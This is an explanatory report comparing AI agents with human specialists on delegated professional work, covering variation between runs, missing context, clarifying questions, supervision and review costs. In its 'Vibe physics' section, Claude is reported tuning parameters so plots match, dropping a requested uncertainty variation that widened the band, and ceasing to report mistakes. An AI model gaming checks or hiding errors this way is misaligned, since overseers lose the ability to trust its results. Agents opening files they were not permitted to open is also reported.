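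In Grundl's study, AI agents and human teams produced similar typical estimates of DACA's effect. Repeated runs of the agents varied widely, but the human teams produced more of the extreme estimates, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). Perrett and colleagues found the opposite. Grundl's agents were newer and worked with the actual data, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody knows DACA's true effect, however, so an unusual estimate in his study isn't necessarily a bad one. Language models also reviewed the work and ranked the humans last, but they may favour machine-written reports.

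In an earlier study, 29 teams of researchers used the same dataset to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) reports that 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agents' found that they do. The agents' conclusions clustered around a moderate yes and a weak no, while the humans' were more evenly spread. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) cites a similar study in which 73 teams reached very different estimates on one question about immigration policy. In its own tests, separate runs of AI analysts often reached opposite conclusions.

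*Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) reanalysed data from published studies and found that the language model's results fell within a set tolerance of the original in 65% of studies, compared with 66% for human analysts. The model's estimates also tended to vary most in the studies where the analysts disagreed most. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes from questions that allow several defensible methods.

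Specialists' work can differ in defensible ways without being broken. The human entries in the 2016 contest used many methods, and none had an error anywhere near as bad as the model's worst. But people also produce unusable work. One of the ten professional workbooks in FrontierFinance needed a full restart.

These human figures all describe differences between people or teams. They don't show how much one specialist's work would vary if she repeated a job without remembering her first attempt, which is the closest equivalent to running a model twice. An employer can also learn over time which colleague is careful, but can't tell two runs of the same model apart without examining the results.

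Running a model again costs far less than hiring a second team of statisticians. Someone who ran all twenty Codex scripts could take the median estimate for each dataset. Seventeen of them worked, and five extreme scripts among those could not have pushed the median outside the range of the other twelve. Taking the median protects against occasional large errors, but not against a mistake that most of the runs share, such as misreading a client's request in the same way.

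## Context and instructions supplied before the work

A model may be skilled at the work and still misread a client's request the same way in every run, often because the request left out something the client's usual adviser would have known. GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval, where professionals had written most of this kind of information into the instructions.

### Five kinds of context

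A person who hands over a job usually supplies five things, though rarely all of them in writing.

| What the person supplies | Example | Where a newcomer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | A research supervisor wants to know why a drug failed in older patients before anyone runs another trial | From the supervisor, once she has decided |
| Aim | A bank wants a company valued so that it can set an opening bid | From whoever ordered the valuation |
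| Facts about the organisation or client | A law firm's client has promised a supplier by phone to renew a contract | From the client, because no file records the call |
| Unwritten standards | An investment committee distrusts forecasts that assume record growth | From colleagues, or from proposals the committee rejected |
| Limits on what may be done | A junior lawyer may draft a letter to the other side but not send it | From a written policy, if the firm has one |

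Notes and files can hold the facts, and also the standards and limits once someone writes them down. Someone has to decide what the problem and the aim are before any document can contain them.

Suppose an investment firm hires an analyst who has just finished a master's degree in finance. On her first day, her manager asks her to "update the Harlow note for Thursday". She can value a company, but she doesn't know that the note is a two-page recommendation, that the investment committee meets on Thursday, or that its chair ignores any forecast without a pessimistic case. Unless she asks, she will probably get the note wrong. Six months later, she knows these things and can work from the same request without further explanation.

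A new graduate hired as a financial analyst does better work after six months at the firm. Her knowledge of finance has hardly changed in that time, so most of the improvement comes from context. The firm could check this by giving another new graduate a full handover note on the first morning. If the newcomer does as well as the analyst does after six months, only context was missing. If the work is still worse, the difference is skill or judgement that the analyst developed on the job, such as a sense of which figures look too good to be true.

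A model that starts every job without memory of earlier ones is in the position of a new employee each time. It was trained on far more writing about finance than a new analyst has read, but it can't overhear a conversation or remember that a proposal was rejected last month. The analyst also knows that she is new, which prompts her to ask questions. Comparing a model that has no background with an employee of six months therefore measures context as well as skill. To compare skill alone, a firm would have to give both of them the same handover note.

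### What happens when instructions get shorter

Patwardhan and colleagues ran a similar experiment in reverse, cutting GDPval's instructions to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions no longer explained where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem or exactly how to format the result. GPT-5 still had the files, but professionals graded its work lower, and its main difficulty was working out the missing context. The researchers don't discuss how much worse the results were. They also used an earlier version of the tasks, so the result isn't comparable with GPT-5's published win rate.

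The shortened instructions left out some advice on method as well as context. An employer would expect a master's-level specialist to know how to approach a standard problem, so a model that needs such advice lacks some skill, not only context. The experiment tested only GPT-5, and a professional given the shorter instructions might also have done worse.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI removed information more selectively in *LHAW*. They wanted to be sure that failures didn't come from a lack of skill. For one set of 100 tasks, which require an agent to pick and use software tools, they kept only tasks that three leading models had each completed at least once in three attempts. A language model then deleted one or two pieces of information from each request, and Claude Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 100% to 47%.

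Much of that fall is due to how the tasks were selected. Half of the 100 altered tasks came from a group that agents had failed in every trial, so a score near 50% was almost guaranteed. The result shows that a model can fail because it lacks a single fact, but not how often this happens with ordinary requests.

Completion rates depended heavily on the type of information missing. Opus 4.5 completed about 37% of tasks that lacked a rule or threshold, 41% of those that lacked the location of the data, and 42% of those with an unclear goal, but 92% of those that lacked only jargon or general business knowledge. Judging by the percentages, there were only 12 tasks in that last group. The pattern is still plausible, because a model trained on public text can often guess what a trade term means but not which folder a particular company uses.

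### Files, notes and memory

An obvious way to supply context is to give the agent the organisation's files. *APEX-Agents* (2026) gave agents project files and tools for 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law. At launch in January, the best agent, running on Gemini 3 Flash, completed 24.0% of the tasks on the first attempt. Newer agents would probably do better. The published score doesn't separate the effect of the files from everything else that makes the tasks hard.

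*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides more informative evidence by comparing complete and incomplete versions of the same 48 tasks. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for 20,160 runs in total. With complete information, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs. Some versions did not make clear which files or sources to use. In a sales report task, for example, the researchers replaced the name of the authoritative source with a general reference to the available ones. Success fell to 27.8% when such information was ambiguous and to 19.4% when it was missing.

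Agents in those versions also processed about 62% more text than agents with complete information, probably in part because they were searching for and comparing sources. A larger folder could make this problem worse. A one-line note such as "use the finance team's figures" would solve it, if someone who knows the answer thinks to write it.

Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax, published in October 2026, tests what agents do when the evidence is in the files but the client hasn't raised the issue. It has 50 sets of tax records with 1,789 files in total, and a typical assignment has 30 files. In one assignment, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews at work in five states. The agent has to notice that the company may owe tax in the other four.

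The sale of Anna's flat, from the same benchmark, is a simpler case. To keep her tax break, she must have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. Assuming she had lived there for several years before she moved out in August 2024, the calculation for her two proposed dates and for the deadline that the agent left out is:

- If she sells in October 2026, the five years begin in October 2021, and she lived there for about 34 months of them.
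- If she sells in January 2027, the figure is about 31 months.
- If she sells at the end of August 2027, it is 24 months, the minimum.

Each month of delay removes one month of residence. If her profit were $200,000 and the tax rate 15%, missing the deadline would cost her $30,000.

GPT-6 Astra did not mention the deadline in any of its five attempts, while Claude Opus mentioned it in all five. An agent that checks the two proposed dates correctly already has the rule and the date Anna moved out, so more files would not have helped. The agent needed to consider, as a tax adviser would, what Anna would want to know if her plans changed.

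The best pass rate on DAYJOB: Tax is 10.8%, which belongs to Claude Sonnet 5.5. Two other Claude models come next, Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. These percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 50 assignments, in which case Sonnet 5.5 would have passed 27 of 250 attempts and Fable 5.1 would have passed 24. The order of the top three could easily be due to chance.

The low scores partly reflect a strict standard, because an attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the rubric's criteria. None of the professionals' workbooks in FrontierFinance earned 95% of the marks either. Surge AI sells training data to AI laboratories and advertises its training work on an Nvidia model, so it has a commercial interest in tests that expose models' weaknesses. Experienced tax professionals wrote and reviewed the assignments, and anyone can check the arithmetic in Anna's case,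 but the company chose which cases to describe.

Persistent memory would come closest to giving a model the analyst's six months of context. OpenAI has added an experimental form of it to Codex for GPT-6 Astra. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the window filled up, earlier systems summarized the work so far and could lose details such as why a repair had failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search the text of its earlier windows.

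This should help with a single long project. Learning an investment committee's preferences over months of separate jobs is a different problem, and no published experiment appears to have tested the same model with and without that kind of memory. Memory could also cause a mistake, such as a wrong accounting year, to be repeated in every later report.

### When to ask and when to assume

Nobody can write down everything in advance, so a good worker also has to notice what is missing and decide whether to ask. Let *p* be the chance that the worker's best guess is wrong, *L* the cost if it is, and *c* the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when:

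*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a junior lawyer has a 20% chance of guessing wrong about which country's law governs a contract, and a wrong guess would waste three hours. Guessing would waste 36 minutes on average, so she should ask if the question takes two minutes. If she is equally unsure about the font, which takes a minute to change, she should pick one. A wrong guess can do much more harm when nobody can undo it or is likely to notice it. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the wait for a reply, and the user's loss of trust in an agent that asks too much.

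When agents could question a simulated user, Opus 4.5's success rate on the tool tasks rose from 47% to 78%, recovering 31 of the 53 points it had lost. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 97% of its attempts, compared with 73% for Opus 4.5, but gained only about as much. On software repairs, Gemini 3 Flash never asked any questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, likewise concludes that excess questions can waste the user's effort without improving the result.

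A brief description of the user changed how often a model asked questions. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was present and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When they described a busy executive who should not be disturbed, it asked 124. The benefit of asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points on a score that gives partial credit, but proportionally less than the number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 had mostly dropped its less useful questions, which suggests some ability to identify which ones mattered.

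The simulated user in this experiment was a language model that knew what was missing and replied at once. Real clients are often less helpful, as are patients who tell a chatbot too little about their symptoms. Opus 4.5 would therefore probably gain less from asking a busy manager questions than the 31 points it gained here.

In AM-Bench, agents could ask questions but received no replies. When the request left out the goal, they succeeded in only 12.5% of runs. This figure understates the ability of agents that sensibly stopped to ask what the user wanted, because those runs counted as failures. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by replacing each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. This raised the success rate to 36.6%, still less than half the rate with complete information from the start. The harness influenced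 how often agents asked questions. With incomplete instructions, they did so in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three.

Missing restrictions were more dangerous, because the agents kept working. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but all of those finished runs broke an unstated rule. Answering the agents' questions would have raised the success rate only from zero to an estimated 3.2%, because they so rarely asked about restrictions.

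A score of zero is harsh for an agent that nobody had told about the rules. A new employee might break some of them too, but would probably hesitate before opening a file of passwords, which some of the tasks prohibit. Huang and colleagues advise users to first state what an agent may do and which data it may open.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when instructions were complete, but the two lowest average rates when instructions were incomplete. A model's skill on well-defined tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how much context it needs.

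When agents receive missing information also matters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prevented agents from asking questions and supplied the missing information at set points in the work. They counted an agent as successful if it completed a task at least once in three attempts. On one set of tasks with an unclear goal, the success rate was 40% for agents that never received the information and 80% for those that had it from the start. The rate was 78% when the information came a tenth of the way through the work, and 50% when it came 30% of the way through. By 70% of the way through, the information no longer helped.

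When the missing item was a data source, the success rate was 33% if it was never supplied, 46% if it was supplied a tenth of the way through, and 36% if it was supplied halfway through. Gulati and colleagues, who work at PwC, conclude that this kind of information keeps its value until about halfway. However, the gain at that point was a small one of three percentage points, and most of the benefit had already gone by 30% of the way through.

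In 300 additional sessions, agents could ask questions whenever they wanted. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through, far too late to clarify an unclear goal. All three models are from 2025, and newer ones may time their questions better.

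Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask questions before starting either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their alternative is to train a model with two rewards, one for asking only when a request is ambiguous and one for asking questions whose answers make the correct result more likely.

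OpenAI claims to have improved this behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, saying that the model fills in routine gaps itself and "asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits, but it holds off on consequential decisions until the user replies. In OpenAI's demonstration, a user wanted a personal website for a career change. GPT-5.6 Sol built one in about 13 minutes without asking anything, while Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which career the user was moving into.

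That was the right question, because a website for a future nurse wouldn't help a future architect. But OpenAI chose the example and doesn't report how often Astra asks unnecessary questions or fails to ask necessary ones. AM-Bench included GPT-5.6 Sol but not Astra, so its results can't confirm or contradict the claim.

A model can also fail to request information it needs because it relies on an unchecked assumption. In another DAYJOB: Tax assignment, a separating couple wanted to know how to divide their retirement accounts. Claude Opus 5.5 responded that they weren't legally married and recommended that each keep their own. Surge AI describes this as advice built on an unverified assumption. An adviser would have wanted to establish whether they were married before recommending anything. The same model family missed this basic question even though it caught Anna's deadline every time.

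### A problem of access or of judgement

One view is that models already have the skill and mainly lack information. If so, people should quickly need to supply less context as companies connect models to their files, keep records of past jobs and let agents ask questions. Pu and colleagues' results support this up to a point. The models could complete the tasks when they had all the information, and by asking questions, Opus 4.5 recovered more than half of what it had lost.

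The opposing view is that the hard part is judging which information matters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues that GDPval misses much of what jobs involve, and notes that GPT-5.2 matched the experts while AI's effect on the economry remained small. That small effect is weak evidence about judgement, because new technology spreads slowly for many reasons. Patwardhan and colleagues note that electricity took decades to spread. DAYJOB: Tax supports this view more directly, because its agents have the records and still overlook what a client needs to know.

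Access alone therefore seems unlikely to close the gap, but a lack of judgement need not be permanent. In one case, Claude Opus found Anna's deadline in all five attempts, using the same records that Astra had. Such a difference between models would be hard to explain if the problem were a fixed limit of language models. Li and colleagues also treat the decision to ask as something a model can learn.

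However good models become, people will still have to supply some context, because it consists of their own decisions. A bank could learn from a model with perfect memory how cautious its last ten bids were, but it would still have to decide how much it is willing to risk on the next one. It would have to explain that decision to a specialist with twenty years' experience too.

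## Steering and checking the work

Even when a request is complete, someone still has to correct the model as it works and decide whether the result is right. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who rated Claude at the level of a second-year graduate student, kept an unusually detailed record of this work. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in the last two weeks of December 2025 and described it in *Vibe physics*, which Anthropic published in March 2026.

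### The physics problem

First-year theoretical physics students in Schwartz's department mostly take classes. In their second year, they get a well-defined project that is almost certain to succeed, often a follow-up to earlier work. More advanced students choose their own direction and sometimes discover that the original question was wrong. Schwartz picked a second-year project because he could do the calculation himself and check every step. Many American students start a doctorate straight after a bachelor's, so a second-year student is close to master's level.

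The project concerned collisions between electrons and their antimatter counterparts, positrons. These collisions produce a spray of particles, and physicists describe its shape with a number called the C-parameter. It is 0 when all the particles fly along one line and 1 when they spread evenly in every direction.

In the simplest approximation that gives the spray any width, three particles come out. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are their energies, each divided by half the total, then the three add up to 2 and:

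C = 6(1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂)(1 − *x*₃) / (*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃)

With three particles, C is largest when they share the energy equally, so that each *x* is 2/3 and C is 3/4. C can exceed 3/4 only if the spray has at least four particles. The approximation therefore predicts a substantial number of collisions just below 3/4 and none just above it, a sudden drop that doesn't occur in nature.

The next correction makes the prediction worse because it contains the square of the logarithm of C − 3/4, which grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. To get a sensible curve, physicists must add up the largest terms from an infinite series of corrections, a procedure called resummation. Schwartz explains in the resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), that he and other colleagues had already done this for two similar measures of shape.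 Claude's job was to extend their method to a third.

### How Schwartz supervised Claude

Schwartz first asked all the leading models for the whole paper in a single request, and they all failed. He then set himself strict rules for supervising Claude. He could type instructions and paste in calculations by GPT and Gemini, but he could not edit files or paste in his own calculations.

The three models each drafted a plan, and Claude broke the merged version into 102 tasks in seven stages. It saved a summary of each task in a file so it could look up earlier results. The first pass took about two and a half hours and needed correction, because Claude declared the first stage finished after seven of its 14 tasks.

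By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. It had got an old simulation program running, written the analysis code, combined results from earlier papers and worked through long stretches of algebra. With some help fixing stray factors of two, it got its theoretical curve to match the simulation. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz found problems when reading it closely.

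Schwartz found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make its plots match instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatches. The worst example was a plot of the prediction with an uncertainty band. Physicists draw such a band by varying certain arbitrary settings in the calculation and seeing how far the result moves. Schwartz had asked for three kinds of variation. Claude dropped one because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve.

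The plot looked exactly as a physicist would hope. Claude had also stopped reporting mistakes when Schwartz asked it to look for them, so he had to find the problem by going through the work himself. He concluded he would have to check every step.

A more serious error was in the formula at the start of the paper, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first. He needed hours to confirm the error, but only two sentences to tell Claude which part was wrong and that it had to derive a replacement from first principles. Claude fixed the formula and recalculated what followed.

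Schwartz also had to tell Claude which standard checks to run. Claude could then do one in about five minutes, while a student new to the check might take two weeks. He had GPT and Gemini check the calculations as well. Agreement among the three models was a good sign, but in a few cases all of them had missed the same terms. Models trained on much the same textbooks can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations.

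The project took 270 sessions, 110 drafts and about 50 to 60 hours of Schwartz's time.

### The tenfold speed-up and the value of supervision

Schwartz estimates that the paper would have taken him three to five months alone, or one to two years with a second-year student. He concludes that Claude made his research ten times faster. Three to five months is about six to eleven times as long as two weeks, so his figure is near the top of that range. It also relies on a guess about work he didn't do, and such guesses can be far off, as the banker's time estimates for FrontierFinance were.

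The hours of supervision are more informative than the speed-up. A professor who meets a student for an hour a week over one to two years spends roughly 50 to 100 hours on the project. By that estimate, Claude needed about as much supervision as a student would, but over two weeks. Schwartz says he would also have had to check everything in a student's first project. But the student would need less help with the next one, while Claude would start again with only the files and instructions Schwartz had saved.

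Karthik Duraisamy, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that the supervision mattered most. In *The final few feet*, he writes that Claude could get close to the answer by itself, but that the last part took hours of expert verification that no harness could yet replace. The wrong formula supports his argument, because a person without Schwartz's training could have typed the same two-sentence correction but wouldn't have known it was needed.

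Claude's failure when given a single request is weaker evidence that it needed supervision, because in the supervised version it also had a plan, files and a way to run code. Schwartz says that moving from a chat window to Claude Code made a big difference. Nobody has tested how far Claude would have got with the same plan and tools but no physicist. Kirgis and colleagues tested unsupervised agents in a different field, and even with good tools the agents produced two papers that reviewers rejected.

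Both Claude and Schwartz contributed to the science. Claude derived the new formula and did all the calculations, while Schwartz chose the problem, found the faults and took responsibility for the result. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity at a physics conference that March, said that asking good questions was still entirely a human job. That was true in this project, since Schwartz had chosen the question before Claude began.

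The physicist Douglas Natelson points out in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) that Schwartz isn't a neutral observer, since his essay appeared on the website of the company that sells Claude and recommends paying for a subscription. Natelson also mentions a colleague who found AI tools much less effective on little-explored problems. One of Natelson's readers asked how many problems Schwartz had tried before he found one that worked. Schwartz doesn't say, but he reports that most of his attempts at ambitious problems since then have failed. The paper shows that close supervision can succeed, but it doesn't show how often it does.

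### Shih's equations and the value of user expertise

David Shih, a physicist at Rutgers University, divided the work similarly. Calculations in particle physics can produce equations with hundreds of terms that simplify to a few. Shih noticed that simplifying an equation resembles solving a Rubik's Cube. He started with simple equations, scrambled them with mathematical operations and recorded the steps that would undo the scrambling. A machine-learning system trained on these examples could simplify equations it had never seen.

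Shih came up with the idea, and Claude Code wrote the programs, ran the experiments, made the plots and helped write the paper. According to Rutgers' *When Your Research Partner Is Actually Artificial Intelligence*, Claude worked much faster than a person but sometimes repeated the same mistakes, so Shih had to supervise it closely. The university doesn't report how many hours the supervision took.

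Shih's results were probably easier to check than Schwartz's. Anyone can test a simplified equation by putting the same numbers into it and the original and comparing the answers. This kind of test could not have caught Schwartz's wrong formula, because nobody had the right one to compare it with.

Schwartz and Shih are both leading specialists, so their projects can't show what less expert users achieve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It counts a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and the record contains hard evidence, such as passed tests. Users who appeared to be novices at the task had verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for those at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without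 producing any code 19% of the time, while the rate for everyone else was 5% to 7%.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, which suggests a working knowledge of the subject is enough to steer Claude on everyday tasks. However, a language model rated both the users' expertise and the success of their sessions from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make the user look less expert, which would exaggerate the link between expertise and success.

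### Why checking can cost as much as doing

Suppose a model produces 100 figures for a report and five are wrong. If nobody knows which five, someone has to check all 100, which would take just as long if only one were wrong. Checking a random sample of 20 is quicker and gives a rough estimate of how many figures are wrong, but it would find only one of the five errors on average, and there is a 32% chance that it would find none.

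The total time an expert spends on a delegated task is, on average:

expert time = specifying + checking + (1 − *p*) × redoing

Suppose a task would take the expert seven hours, and the chance *p* that the model's result is acceptable is 0.6. If she needs half an hour to specify the task and an hour to check the result, and does the task herself when the result is unacceptable, she spends an average of 0.5 + 1 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.3 hours. If checking takes four hours, the average is 7.3 hours, more than the seven she would need to do it all herself.

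Delegation saves time only if specifying and checking together take less than *p* times as long as doing the task. In this example, the limit for checking is 3.7 hours. A better model raises that limit but doesn't shorten a thorough check.

| Chance that the result is acceptable | Expert time with 1 hour of checking | Expert time with 4 hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 hours | 7.3 hours |
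| 80% | 2.9 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 95% | 1.85 hours | 4.85 hours |
| 100% | 1.5 hours | 4.5 hours |

If the model succeeds 60% of the time and checking takes an hour, the expert spends most of their time redoing failed work. At a 95% success rate, specifying the task and checking the result take up about four-fifths of the expert's time. As models improve, these two activities therefore make up a larger share of the remaining human work.

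The formula assumes that the expert catches every bad result and redoes it from scratch. Repairing a result is often quicker than redoing it, which makes delegation more attractive. Missed errors make it less attractive. If *p* is 0.6 and she misses one in ten bad results, and each miss adds 20 hours compared with catching the error, the average time rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.8 hours.

An expert can check less when errors do little harm. A list of ideas for a staff party doesn't need an hour of review to catch a wrong date.

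### GDPval's estimate of time saved

Patwardhan and colleagues did a similar calculation for GDPval. A professional took an average of 404 minutes to complete one of the 220 open tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess the result. GPT-5 produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, roughly 90 times faster.

Suppose a professional reviews GPT-5's work and redoes the task unless the model's version beats the human one, which happened 39.0% of the time. The total time is then 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times the unaided speed. If the professional instead kept asking GPT-5 for new versions until one was good enough, the work would go at 1.39 times the unaided speed. GPT-4o won so rarely that trying it once would slow the work to 0.87 times the unaided speed.

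The calculation is pessimistic in counting every tie and narrow loss as a failure. When other professionals reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or catastrophic. If people had to redo only those results, they would redo at most about 18% of tasks, and GPT-5 would make the work at least 2.2 times faster.

The estimate is optimistic in other respects. It leaves out the time needed to specify the task, which the task writers had already done, and the harm from mistakes the reviewer misses. Reviewers rated about 3% of the sampled losses as catastrophic, meaning the result would have been harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. The harm from one wrong diagnosis could far outweigh the time saved on many other tasks.

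Newer models win more often, but review limits how much time they can save. Even if a model took no time and always produced acceptable work, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up to 404/109, or about 3.7 times. Unlike someone checking work before using it, the graders compared two or more versions, which may take longer than checking one, but they weren't responsible for the result.

A fair comparison would also count the time spent reviewing the professional's work, since a manager often reads a report before it goes to a client. Adding 109 minutes of review to every human version would raise GPT-5's advantage from 1.12 to about 1.2.

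### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewer

Programmers can check much of their work automatically by running tests. If passing the tests proved that the work was good, checking would take almost no human time. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined how far passing tests shows that work is good.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model passes if its code gets through a set of automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 changes that models had written for three of these projects. METR didn't tell them who had written each change. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them.

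METR used the 68% acceptance rate for human-written changes as its baseline, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted scored 50%. Even on this more generous scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their changes than when automatic tests did. Maintainers would have rejected about half the changes that passed the tests.

Some rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR doesn't regard the result as a fixed limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only a comment or two, but those comments are still human guidance, which a test score doesn't measure.

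The difference is larger when METR expresses it as a time horizon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests, but about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few long tasks.

Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model in the study and is now several releases old. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports more recent results from FrontierCode, a harder benchmark that the company Cognition designed with help from more than 20 maintainers. Claude Opus 4.8 failed about 87% of the benchmark's hardest tasks. The two studies use different tasks, so they can't show whether models have become better or worse at satisfying maintainers.

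### Review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average active developer produced 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI tools probably account for only part of the increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month, they attributed a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the tools. This estimate is also uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use AI.

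The company had 3.1 times as many changes as before but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle, so the company had people check a smaller share.

| Share of code changes that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

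People still reviewed more than twice as many changes in total as before (3.1 × 68/89 ≈ 2.4), but most of each reviewer's extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled.

After adjustment for size, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion than other changes by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues' larger analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds. These differences are modest, so the number of changes strained reviewers at this company more than the extra work on each one did.

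Code quality showed no obvious drop with less human review. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden decline, but warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

This result is compatible with METR's. Maintainers may reject code for poor style, but a company rarely removes a working feature for that reason. Poor style would cause problems later, when somebody has to understand the code to change it. The company's experience is also atypical, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most.

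Open-source AI projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. That group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so part of the difference reflects who these people are and how they already worked.

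### How to measure guidance

The easiest way to measure guidance is to count how often a person steers the work during a task, but this treats all interventions equally. Schwartz's request to move a label on a plot and his correction of the central formula would each count as one, though only the second saved the paper. The count also falls when a user puts more instructions into the original request or stops reading the output.

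Software logs can make the count even less meaningful. Schwartz's project generated 51,248 messages, but most must have come from Claude and its tools, because he would have had to write one about every four seconds to type them all in 55 hours.

Expert minutes per accepted deliverable is the total time experts spend specifying, steering and checking the work, including time on failed attempts, divided by the number of results they accept. If a lawyer spends 12 hours on ten memos from a model and accepts eight, the figure is 90 minutes per accepted memo. For Schwartz's paper, it was 3,000 to 3,600 minutes.

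This is the most useful measure for an employer, who can compare it with the time an expert would need to do the work alone. But it depends on how strict the reviewer is. A reviewer who approved everything unread would get an excellent score, and the silent approvals at the company that He and colleagues studied would have improved its figure whether or not the code was good. To prevent this, someone else could thoroughly audit a random sample of the accepted work. The figure also depends on the expert's experience. A less experienced physicist might have taken far longer than Schwartz to find the wrong formula, or never found it.

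One measure of who controls the work is the share of decisions a person makes. For the Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had a language model list the decisions in each session and attribute them to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. AI laboratories also publish figures on how much of their own research is led by models.

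A share of decisions gives trivial and crucial decisions equal weight. It also depends on users' habits and on what the language model classifies as a decision.

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each instruction. The average was about five for novices and 12 for experts, perhaps because the experts' instructions were more precise. Fewer instructions don't necessarily mean that a model needs less expertise from its user, since each one may draw on more of it.

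All of these measures need a human baseline. If a manager spends 90 minutes guiding a model on each memo, that is only slightly more than the job normally requires if she spends 80 minutes guiding a newly hired master's graduate, but more than four times as much if she spends 20. None of the supervision and review studies described here measured how long managers spend guiding human specialists on the same tasks.

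## Specialist and model together compared with the model alone

Supervision like Schwartz's takes many hours of an expert's time, so it matters how much it improves the result. Researchers can measure this by comparing people who work with a model, similar people who work alone, and the model alone. Many experiments leave out the model-only group, so they can't show whether the person improved on what the model would have done alone.

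### Three claims that need different comparisons

| Claim | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| The person does better with the model | Both together against the person alone |
| The model does better with the person | Both together against the model alone |
| The model needs the person | The model alone against the standard the work must meet |

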